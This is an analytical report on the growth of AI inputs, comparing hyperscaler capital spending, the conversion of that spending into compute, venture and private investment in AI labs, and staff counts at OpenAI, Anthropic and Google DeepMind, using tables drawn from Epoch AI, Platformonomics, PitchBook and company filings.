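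A lab can therefore speed up even when the industry doesn't, though only until it runs out of other people's chips. Epoch illustrates this with two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4x per year while the total grows 3x. Their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is

20% × (4/3)^t

The last column below shows how fast everyone else's computing power could grow in the meantime.

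| Year | The two labs' share | Growth of all other computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6x |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4x |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1x |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3x |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% midway through the sixth year. By the fifth year, growth for all other users, including Google's and Meta's own businesses, would already have to slow from almost 3x to 1.3x.

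Even at the start, the two labs' rising share of the world's computing stock accounts for only about a fifth of their growth, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The rest comes from growth in the stock itself. Increasing their share from 20% to 100% would multiply their compute by at most five, or 0.7 OOM, which is about how much frontier training compute grows in one year.

Epoch's example may also overestimate how long the labs can keep growing this fast. Growth in the world's stock of chips is already slowing toward 2.5x per year, the growth rate of chip sales. If the stock grew at that rate from the start, two labs growing 4x per year would use up all the chips in about three and a half years. Five labs that started with 40% of the stock would do so in two years.

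AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which started from March 2025, predicted the concentration of compute in the leading AI companies, whose share of the world total it projected would grow by the end of 2027. It projected that the total would grow 2.25x per year, down from 3x in 2025.

Once the labs have most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x annual growth would then require the world's AI capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even after accounting for falling compute prices. It considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

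OpenAI's plans point to somewhat slower growth. The company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power will grow 2.5x per year from the end of 2025, compared with about 3x per year over the previous two years.

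## Capital spending by the large cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so other companies' accounts are the first place much of the money behind it appears. Five hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) do most of the building. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds that their capital expenditure (capex) has grown about 70% per year since March 2023. That is much faster than in earlier years, but the change looks bigger than it was because the starting date falls in a slump.

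### What capex includes

Capital spending, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as land, buildings, power equipment, servers and chips. A company pays for these assets early, then spreads the cost over each one's useful life as depreciation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Google's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which Google expects to last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

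Companies' own capex figures aren't comparable, mainly because of finance leases, which let a company get servers now and pay for them over their useful life. On earnings calls, Microsoft counts the full value of new leases, plus equipment received but not yet paid for. Meta counts lease repayments instead, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. Leases made up $29 billion of Microsoft's $118 billion in capex in 2025, about a quarter.

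A switch between leasing and buying can also look like growth in spending. Amazon's cash spending in 2020 was 2.4 times its 2019 level, according to Platformonomics (2021), but its total including leases rose only 69%.

Epoch AI built a consistent series from the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where standard electronic tags identify each item. For each quarter, it added cash payments for property and equipment to the value of new finance leases. Oracle's quarters don't line up with the calendar, so Epoch matched them to the nearest calendar quarters. Meta and Oracle don't tag new leases directly, so Epoch inferred them from changes in the balance sheet. An exponential curve fitted from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 gives growth of 72% per year, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. At that rate, spending doubles every 15 months.

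Some spending on AI infrastructure isn't recorded as capital spending. Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies and books the rent as an operating cost. Meta owns only 20% of the $27 billion venture that is building its Louisiana data centers, and will pay to use them.

### Ten years of spending

Epoch's series begins in 2022, too late to show what spending was normal before ChatGPT. Charles Fitzgerald has compiled a longer series on his technology blog, Platformonomics. *Follow the CAPEX* (2017) added leases to cash purchases from company filings, and annual updates have continued the series through *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The table covers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its last row is the sum of the companies' latest guidance.

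| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33 | |
| 2017 | 44 | 1.35x |
| 2018 | 68 | 1.5x |
| 2019 | 73.5 | 1.07x |
| 2020 | 97 | 1.32x |
| 2021 | 124 | 1.28x |
| 2022 | 127 | 1.02x |
| 2023 | 127 | 1.00x |
| 2024 | 212 | 1.67x |
| 2025 | 344 | 1.62x |
| 2026 (guidance) | 590 | 1.71x |

The jump in 2018 may partly reflect a change of definition. Platformonomics (2018) counted capital leases in the 2017 total, while later editions also included buildings that landlords put up for Amazon. But Google's spending, which involves no leases, did jump that year. Finboard's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL) Cash flow* shows it rising from $9.9 billion in 2015 to $13.2 billion in 2017 and $25.1 billion in 2018. It then fell for two years and in 2021 was still below the 2018 level. Google used to replace its servers about every four years, so its spending came in waves.

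Amazon accounted for most of the increase in capital spending in 2020 and 2021, and much of that increase was unrelated to computing. During the pandemic, Amazon doubled its fulfillment network and built its own delivery system. According to Platformonomics (2022), Amazon's finance chief said that just under 40% of capex went to computing infrastructure, just under 30% to warehouses and just under 25% to transport.

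Amazon's spending then fell 9% in 2022, which Platformonomics (2023) attributes to the retail business, since spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division, kept rising. In 2023 AWS spending fell too, by 10%. If we count only the AWS part of Amazon's spending, the three companies' combined capex rose about 12% in 2023, so spending at their computing businesses grew modestly even though the total was flat.

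### How the starting date changes the answer

The next table splits the years from 2016 to 2025 at four different dates and gives the average growth factor before and after each one. It also shows Google and Microsoft alone, to exclude Amazon's spending on warehouses.

| Split at | All three, before | All three, after | Google and Microsoft, before | Google and Microsoft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
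| 2019 | 1.31x | 1.29x | 1.27x | 1.31x |
| 2021 | 1.30x | 1.29x | 1.20x | 1.43x |
| 2022 | 1.25x | 1.39x | 1.20x | 1.52x |
| 2023 | 1.21x | 1.65x | 1.20x | 1.69x |

Measured from the pandemic peak of 2021, total capex did not accelerate. It was flat for two years and then grew very fast for two, which averaged out to the old growth rate of about 1.3x a year, and spending in 2025 was slightly below the 2016 to 2021 trend. Measured from 2023, growth in orders of magnitude per year appears to have become 2.6 times as fast. If the companies spend what they have announced, 2026 will be the first year in which the total is clearly above the old trend, by about a quarter.

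The same effect appears in the figures for all five companies. Voronoi puts their combined capex at $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025, which is growth of 1.4x per year. Epoch's figure of 1.72x per year covers a period that starts only a few months later, but the later start excludes most of the slump.

The Google and Microsoft figures are the better evidence of a real acceleration. Their growth was 1.20x before the split and faster after it, whether the split falls in 2021, 2022 or 2023, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of year. The 2022 split deserves the most weight because it marks ChatGPT's release.

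Total capital spending rose sharply in 2024, the same year that AI capabilities began to improve faster. In 2023, Meta's spending had fallen from $32 billion to $28 billion, and Google's had risen by just 2%. Only Microsoft, which hosted OpenAI's models, had a large increase that year, of 45%. A large data center takes about two years to build, so the new buildings came too late to explain the speed-up, although chips installed in existing ones could have arrived in time.

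### AI's share of the total

No large cloud company publishes the share of its capital spending that goes to AI. The closest estimate for the start of the boom is for Microsoft in 2023, when capital spending rose by four percentage points of revenue after years at 13% to 14%. Platformonomics (2024) treats that increase, about $9 billion or 22% of Microsoft's capital spending, as spending on AI.

The AI share of capex was probably lower before 2023. Nvidia's computing revenue from all customers was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that nearly matches 2022. Even if all of that had come from the five companies, it would have been only 7% of their capex. Doubling that to allow for buildings, other equipment and Google's own chips gives a rough guess of 14%.

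Most of the large cloud companies' capital spending now goes to AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about 75% of the spending then forecast for 2026 would go directly to AI infrastructure. Some of the rest supports AI indirectly, because AI products also need ordinary servers and storage.

If AI's share of the five companies' capex rose from 14% in 2022 to 75% in 2026, while the total rose from $162 billion to about $790 billion, then AI capex grew about 2.3x per year and all other capex grew 1.09x. If the 2022 share was 7%, AI capex grew 2.7x per year, and if it was 22%, 2.0x. All three rates are well above the total's growth of 1.5x per year.

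This shift in the mix can make total capex accelerate even if AI capex doesn't. If AI starts at 14% of the total and the two parts grow at those constant rates, total spending grows 1.26x in the first year and 1.8x in the fourth, because AI has become most of the budget. The jump in total growth from 2022 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence that AI capex accelerated.

The stronger evidence is from 2023, when Nvidia's computing revenue more than tripled while the combined capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell slightly. At least part of the spending on AI chips must have replaced other spending. AI capex could accelerate before total capex because companies were cutting spending on warehouses and delaying ordinary server upgrades.

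### Two independent counts

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, tracks about 20 large cloud and internet companies. Its *Hyperscale Capex Reached $22 billion in Q4 and is Still Growing Rapidly* (2018) put their capex at almost $75 billion in 2017. IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research* (2023) gives Synergy's figure for 2022 as roughly $200 billion, which implies growth of about 1.22x per year.

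Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) reports that the companies spent $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025, almost 180% more than three years earlier. This is growth of 1.41x per year, nearly the same as the five-company figure since 2022. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth was about 1.75 times as fast as before. This is between the two results from splitting the Platformonomics data at 2022, which are 1.5 times for all three companies and 2.3 times for Google and Microsoft.

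Dell'Oro Group, another research firm, counts only data center spending, which excludes Amazon's warehouses. By its count, large cloud companies' spending grew 57% in 2025, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*. Platformonomics finds 66% growth in the total capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* reports that the same four companies' data center spending in the first quarter of 2026 was 78% higher than a year earlier. The two firms' growth rates for any one year differ by several percentage points, but both find very fast recent growth.

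### From dollars to computing power

Growth in the computing power bought equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Capex has grown 1.72x per year since 2023, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49x per year. Multiplying these gives 2.56x per year, with a range of 2.3x to 3.0x using the ends of both 90% intervals. This is close to the growth in sales of AI computing power, which has been 2.5x per year since 2024. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for nearly 60% of the 2.56x growth, and performance per dollar accounts for the rest.

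The calculation needs four assumptions:

- Chips take a constant share of capex.
- Spending by other chip buyers grows as fast as the hyperscalers' spending.
- The delay between paying for a chip and receiving it stays the same.
- General inflation is small, because the performance figure is adjusted for it and the capex figure isn't. (At 3% inflation, the result falls from 2.56x to 2.5x.)

The annual figures show that the constant share is the weakest of these. Capex here is the Platformonomics total for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, including the 2024 figures from Platformonomics (2025). Chip spending, performance and computing power are Epoch's estimates for the whole market.

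| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| Performance per dollar | 1.2x | 1.9x |
| Computing power predicted from capex | 1.9x | 3.2x |
| Computing power actually bought | 3.8x | 3.1x |
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1x | 1.6x |

The method works well for 2025 but misses half the growth in 2024. Chip spending grew nearly twice as fast as capex that year, so either chips took a much larger share of the hyperscalers' budgets or other buyers expanded faster. The close match between the averages is partly luck. The method also can't be extended to years before 2023, when AI was a small part of capex.

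The 2024 shift of capital spending toward AI can't happen again on the same scale. If 75% of capital spending already goes to AI, moving the rest there would give a one-time increase in AI spending of only a third.

Higher prices may keep computing power from growing in step with capital spending in 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026) quotes Dell'Oro's Baron Fung as saying that memory and storage prices had substantially raised the cost of servers. TrendForce expected shipments of AI servers to rise only 31% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Computing power is growing faster than shipments because each new server does more work than an old one. But if higher prices held the gain in performance per dollar to 1.3x, for example, spending growth of 1.72x would buy only 2.2x as much computing power.

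### Spending in 2026 and plans for 2027

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, but the growth was very uneven.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 114% | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 30% | 170 |
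| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135 to 145 |

Microsoft's growth may understate its demand for computing power. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that the company blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity, and that its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

The four companies' guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, about 1.75x their spending in 2025. Their capex grew 1.62x in 2024 and 1.66x in 2025. The growth factor has risen slightly each year, though the 2026 total depends on a quarter that isn't over.

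Forecasts for 2027 show spending still rising, but more slowly. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion together, which would be growth of about 1.37x. Keeping up the 1.72x trend would take almost $1.26 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a more bullish forecast from TrendForce, in which spending by nine American and Chinese companies rises from $957 billion in 2026 to more than $1.5 trillion. That growth of just under 1.6x would still be slower than the doubling in 2026.

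If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the computing power these companies buy would grow about 2.0x in 2027 by Fitzgerald's figure and about 2.3x by TrendForce's. Both are below the current 2.5x.

### How long companies can pay for it

Capex has grown much faster than revenue. The companies Synergy Research Group tracks spent just over 7% of their revenue on capex in 2017, under 9% in 2021 and over 16% in the first half of 2025. In Synergy's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025), the analyst John Dinsdale argued that hyperscalers could comfortably afford this, because telephone companies typically spend 16% to 18% and struggle to grow. MTN Consulting, which tracks a similar group, put the share at 18.9% in early 2026, above the telephone companies' range, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Meta spent 44% of its revenue on capex in 2025, and Microsoft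 spent 39%.

Cash is the more immediate limit. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the five companies' cash capex has grown about 70% per year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, has grown about 23% per year. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It would be about 1.4 times as large one year later and 1.9 times as large after two years, when the companies would need almost as much money from other sources as from their operations.

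Capex seems to be overtaking operating cash flow at roughly the time Epoch's trend implied. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter of 2026, while Epoch's trend had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta in the second half of that year. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and Alphabet's result also included a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own chips for sale. Over the past 12 months, the four largest spenders together still had $62 billion left after capex, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

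The companies can keep investing even if capital spending uses up the cash from their operations, because they remain very profitable and can borrow, issue shares or spend their savings. CFO Dive reports S&P Global's view that AI investment is not yet as financially fragile as the dot-com boom was, though the companies' cash cushion is shrinking. According to S&P Global (2026), the investment cycle turns when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. The limit on spending therefore depends on how much AI earns, which is harder to forecast than cash flow.

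Companies have also committed to a lot of future spending. Google had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, which makes a sudden stop less likely. But even optimistic forecasters expect growth to slow. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026) nearly doubled the firm's previous outlook for 2030. If worldwide data center spending rises from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $3 trillion in 2030, it will grow about 1.3x per year, the same rate as the three cloud companies' capex between 2016 and 2021.

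## Private and venture investment in AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of their computing power and staff with investors' money, so a jump in their funding could be an early sign of faster growth in both. Private investment in AI companies worldwide was eight times as large in 2025 as in 2018. As with capital spending, though, growth since ChatGPT looks fast or slow depending on the starting year, because investment boomed in 2021, slumped for two years and then boomed again.

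### What each series counts

The private investment series in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers venture capital and private equity deals in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The report's corporate investment series adds acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* covers only venture capital, including money from corporations' venture arms. *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026) counts only deals in the United States. CB Insights and Crunchbase publish worldwide totals, which appear in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Sector Remains Steady with Consistent VC Inflows, Shifting Deal Dynamics* (2026) and TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026).

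| Series | Coverage | AI investment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, corporate | Worldwide, with acquisitions and public offerings | $582 billion |
| Stanford HAI, private | Worldwide venture capital and private equity | $345 billion |
| OECD | Worldwide venture capital | $259 billion |
| CB Insights | Private companies worldwide | $226 billion |
| Crunchbase | Companies worldwide | About $210 billion |
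| PitchBook | US venture capital | $209 billion |

The corporate total is the least useful for this question, because the money from an acquisition goes to the company's previous owners, not to its research. SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), more than the $214 billion Stanford HAI counts for all AI acquisitions in 2025.

Databases also define AI companies differently. The OECD uses industry categories and an automated keyword search of company descriptions. PitchBook labels the payments company Stripe and the prediction market Polymarket as AI companies, along with OpenAI. If more companies describe themselves as AI companies, the totals can grow without any extra AI research.

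Funding totals also differ in whether they include debt. Only $7.5 billion of the $20 billion that xAI raised in January 2026 was equity, according to CB Insights' *AI of the tiger* (2026). Companies can buy chips with borrowed money too, but a series limited to share sales leaves it out. Epoch AI's database of lab funding includes debt. It also lists large sales of shares by employees and other existing owners, which bring the company no new money.

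Pledges also complicate funding totals. PitchBook warns that many of the largest rounds arrive in installments or include earlier promises. Anthropic's $65 billion round of spring 2026, for example, included earlier commitments for almost a quarter of the money. For 2025, CB Insights credits OpenAI and Anthropic with a combined $73.5 billion, while Crunchbase credits them with $58.5 billion. The $15 billion difference equals the maximum that Microsoft and Nvidia pledged to Anthropic that November, so CB Insights may have counted the pledge immediately while Crunchbase waited.

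Recent totals can also change a lot after publication. CB Insights' January 2026 figures imply that AI companies raised $143 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reported that the firm's total for the same months of 2026 was $495.5 billion, 2.8 times the year-earlier figure. That implies a 2025 total of about $177 billion, a quarter higher than the January figures implied. Using the earlier total, growth would have been 3.5x.

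### The 2021 peak and the test for acceleration

All figures in this table are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Corporate, worldwide (Stanford HAI) | Private, worldwide (Stanford HAI) | Venture, US (PitchBook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80 | 43 | 30 |
| 2019 | 103 | 58 | 38 |
| 2020 | 222 | 74 | 50 |
| 2021 | 361 | 145 | 121 |
| 2022 | 253 | 113 | 84 |
| 2023 | 201 | 104 | 71 |
| 2024 | 253 | 151 | 116 |
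| 2025 | 582 | 345 | 209 |
| 2026, first half | | | 356 |

All three series fell in 2022 and again in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The OECD series fell from $257 billion in 2021 to $124 billion in 2023 and did not return to its 2021 level until 2025.

| Period | Private, worldwide | Venture, US |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | 1.50x per year | 1.59x per year |
| 2021 to 2025 | 1.24x | 1.15x |
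| 2022 to 2025 | 1.45x | 1.35x |
| 2023 to 2025 | 1.82x | 1.72x |

Investment grew faster in the period through 2025 than in 2018 to 2021 only if the later period starts at the bottom of the slump. If it starts at the previous boom, investment grew much more slowly.

But ending the earlier period in 2021 overstates its growth, because low interest rates and plentiful cash had lifted venture investment of every kind. Ending it in 2020 is fairer, because the later period then includes both the boom and the slump. Private investment worldwide grew 1.31x per year from 2018 to 2020 and 1.36x per year from 2020 to 2025. The US figures are 1.29x and 1.33x. These differences are too small to count as an acceleration, especially since the earlier period has only three annual totals.

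US venture investment in AI surged in 2026, reaching about $427 billion through September, based on figures in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) that appear to continue the PitchBook series. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be close to $500 billion, more than twice the level implied by the 2018 to 2020 trend. Even then, average growth since 2022 would be 1.56x per year, about the same as in 2018 to 2021.

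### Generative AI and the frontier labs

These totals include a lot of investment unrelated to frontier models. From 2012 to 2022, the AI companies that attracted the most venture capital were in transport and self-driving vehicles, according to the OECD. Investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) is a more relevant measure, but estimates for 2025 range from $35 billion at the OECD to $171 billion at Stanford HAI. The OECD figure is low because its data supplier classifies Anthropic, xAI and the French developer Mistral as IT infrastructure. Adding the two categories wouldn't fix this because the OECD's subsets of AI deals can overlap, according to its method note, *Preqin data*.

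Generative AI funding has grown very fast by any definition. In the OECD data, it rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, while total AI investment fell. S&P Global's series starts at $37 billion in 2024 (Struta, 2025). Funding in that series roughly tripled in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 generative AI companies raised $218 billion, about double the total for all of 2025. The category was too small before ChatGPT to give a useful growth rate for comparison.

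A few funding rounds account for much of the recent growth. The next table uses CB Insights' totals, with the 2024 total taken from Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding on Track to Double 2024’s Record Total of $108B*. The labs' 2024 figure is a rough upper limit because it covers all developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models). Crunchbase data imply that these developers raised about $31 billion that year.

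| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI companies | 108 | 226 | 496 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Up to 31 | 86 | About 247 |
| All others | 77 to 108 | 140 | About 249 |

The three labs raised 38% of AI funding in 2025 and about half in 2026, counting all of xAI's January round. Total AI funding grew 2.1x in 2025, or between 1.3x and 1.8x excluding the three labs. The other companies raised 1.8 times as much in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, though the later revision to the 2025 figures would lower that ratio.

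Investment was even more concentrated in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, when five companies received $195.6 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). That was 73% of the $267.2 billion total reported in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*.

Without the three labs' 2025 rounds, PitchBook's US total is about $123 billion, almost exactly what the whole US AI sector raised in 2021. This figure combines data from two databases, but it suggests that funding for the rest of the sector had only returned to its pre-slump level by 2025.

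Quarterly totals depend heavily on when these labs raise money. By CB Insights' count, AI funding in the third quarter of 2026 was about half the average of the previous two quarters, but funding outside the three labs rose by about 20%. The data firms disagree about that quarter's largest funding round. CB Insights lists a $10 billion round by OpenAI, while International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports Crunchbase's finding that the largest rounds were $5 billion each, by Databricks and Safe Superintelligence. The two firms' AI totals are still nearly identical, at $103 billion and $102 billion.

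### From a funding round to chips and salaries

Investors' money becomes a research input in several steps. A lab raises a funding round and signs contracts to rent computing power. The cloud company then installs the chips, and the lab pays as it uses them, partly for research.

In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2027. PitchBook says OpenAI had raised $182 billion in venture capital in total by mid-2026, so it can't pay for the contract from past rounds alone and will need future revenue, more investors or loans.

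Funding is also much less steady than spending. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $73.5 billion in 2025, including any pledges, and their cloud bills came to about $23 billion. They then raised $227 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) had found less than half that amount in total debt and equity for all frontier AI companies up to September 2025. The money may have to last for several years, so a threefold jump in funding doesn't mean that research inputs tripled.

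Customers pay for some of the computing power too. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind and Meta, which had about 40% of the five leading labs' computing power at the end of 2025, don't depend on venture capital.

Money spent on people may buy less extra research than money spent on chips. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a code-generation startup, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. The deal moved experienced people from one company to another. Investors also fund such moves when they back a new lab founded by researchers from an old one. Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders came partly from OpenAI, raised $2 billion in its first round.

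### Money that returns to the investor as sales

Some of the labs' largest investors are also their suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends it on renting computing power, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy the chipmaker's chips. The same $10 billion then appears in venture investment, the lab's compute bill, the cloud company's capital spending and the chipmaker's revenue. Adding the four figures gives $40 billion, but the lab can use only $10 billion worth of chips.

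In November 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. If both companies invest the full amount, Anthropic's purchase will be twice what it receives from them.

When a chipmaker invests in an AI lab that uses the money to buy its chips, the lab gets real hardware, so the deal can speed up research as much as any other investment. But funding and chip revenue are not independent evidence, because a supplier can invest more when its sales are booming, and its investment then adds to those sales. The investment also costs the supplier less than its stated value. If chips that sell for $10 billion cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker gets a $10 billion stake in the lab for $3 billion worth of production.

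### Timing

Funding could help explain the capability speed-up of 2024 only if it arrived by 2023 or early 2024. Total AI investment was falling for most of the period before then, but funding for generative AI companies jumped in 2023. The OECD's estimate of $15.3 billion for that funding is probably too low because of how the OECD classifies the labs. The labs' budgets may well have been growing faster early enough to contribute to the speed-up, even though investment in the sector as a whole was not.

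This adds little to the evidence from hardware, however. The surge in chip sales in 2023 already includes the labs' spending on computing power that year, so counting the funding as a second cause would count the same chips twice. Most of the labs' money also arrived too late to speed up their research inputs before 2024. The $227 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026 is better evidence that they can keep expanding in 2027.

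The private totals may soon stop reflecting how much money the labs raise. SpaceX, xAI's new owner, went public in June 2026, and S&P Global expects OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares by early 2027. Private investment in AI could then fall sharply while the labs raise more money than ever on the stock market.

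## Research headcount at the labs and in industry

The leading AI labs have hired very quickly since ChatGPT's release. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to about 5,300 in September 2026. But these totals include salespeople, lawyers and support staff. The relevant figure is how many people do research or research engineering (building the software that experiments run on), and the labs rarely publish it.

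### Where the counts come from

Official filings are the most reliable source for headcount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the company's registration filing for its public share sale, which lists roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

A pension filing supports the first number. Anthropic's *Annual Return/Report of Employee Benefit Plan* (2025) lists 273 active participants in its US retirement plan at the start of 2024 and 870 at the end, a 3.2x increase. The best figures for total staff at those times are about 300 and 940, which imply nearly the same growth, 3.1x. Plan participants were a little over 90% of total staff at both dates.

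Accounts filed in one country can leave out almost all of a company's staff. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year, when the whole company had perhaps 3,000. DeepMind's UK accounts are more useful because the lab has its headquarters in London, but they leave out researchers employed abroad by other Google companies. Annual averages are also lower than year-end counts when a company is growing. If headcount grows steadily at 3x per year, the annual average is only 61% of the year-end count.

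OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must make their tax returns public. Its return for 2016 listed 52 employees. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company that took on its staff, so the nonprofit's later returns are little help in tracking its headcount.

For most other dates, press reports are the best evidence. Epoch AI collects them in a public database and looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, though companies don't always measure this the same way. Epoch AI warns that a count may be months old when it is published. If a company grows 3x per year and a newspaper publishes two counts a year apart, growth appears to be 2.3x when only the second count is three months old, and 3.9x when only the first is.

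Data firms such as RocketReach and LeadIQ sell headcount estimates, which can draw on LinkedIn profiles, company surveys and news reports. Their counts for OpenAI agreed with press reports until the end of 2023 and were about twice as high after that. The reason for the gap is unclear because the firms don't publish their methods. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher numbers.

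Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, listed 4,155 Anthropic employees in February 2026, but steady growth between the dates of Anthropic's two official figures would have given about 2,800. If the official figures and this count are all correct, Anthropic more than quadrupled its staff in 13 months and then added only 28% in the next eight. Another Contrary Research profile lists 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471% since 2022. That implies about 190 in 2022, more than twice the 85 that The Information reported for the start of 2023.

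### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind since 2018

The letters in the table show the source of each number: D for a company statement or official filing, P for a press report, M for a market-research count and E for an estimate from a trend line.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 80 (E) | | 600 (E), DeepMind only |
| March 2019 | 100 (D) | | |
| Early 2023 | 375 (P) | 85 (P) | |
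| April 2023 | | | *Merger with Google Brain* |
| Late 2023 | 770 (P) | 300 (P) | |
| End of 2024 | 2,000 (E) | 940 (D) | |
| Autumn 2025 | 2,900 (E) or 7,400 (M) | 2,000 (E) or 2,300 (M) | 6,700 (E) |
| September 2026 | 5,000 (E) | 5,300 (D) | |
| End of 2026 | 8,000 (planned) | | |

OpenAI's staff grew about 1.4x per year from March 2019, when the company said it employed around 100 people, to February 2023, and then doubled in the rest of 2023. The counts in Epoch AI's database imply growth of about 1.7x per year up to autumn 2025, and the estimates in the table extend that trend.

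OpenAI's headcount growth may have sped up again in 2026. ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, a blog post for salespeople, mentions a plan for 8,000 staff by the end of the year, about 40% more than the 1.7x trend would give. But the source is weak, and OpenAI may not reach the planned number.

Anthropic's staff growth has gradually slowed, from 3.5x in 2023 to 3.1x in 2024 and about 2.7x per year from then to September 2026. This agrees with Contrary Research's account of remarks by Dario Amodei, who described growing from about 300 people to 950 in under a year and then hiring more slowly. Epoch's staff counts from press reports imply growth of 3x per year up to autumn 2025, which fits the official numbers well. This is some reason to trust Epoch's database on OpenAI, for which there is no official figure.

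The Google DeepMind column can't show whether headcount growth changed, because reorganizations added people who already worked at Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and in October 2024 it moved the Gemini app team into the lab. A trend line through the public counts gives growth of 1.4x per year, but part of that growth came from reorganization. If the merger alone had raised the count by two-thirds, for example, growth from hiring over seven years would have been about 1.3x per year.

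Google DeepMind was also the largest of the three labs in autumn 2025, at least by the lower counts for the other two. If each lab kept growing at its own trend rate, their combined staff would grow about 1.75x in the following year. That is much closer to OpenAI's rate than to Anthropic's 3x, but the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share of the total grew, as it would for the labs' combined revenue.

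Smaller AI companies also hired quickly in 2023. The Information reported that Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 to 275 people that year, and the video company Synthesia from 139 to 300.

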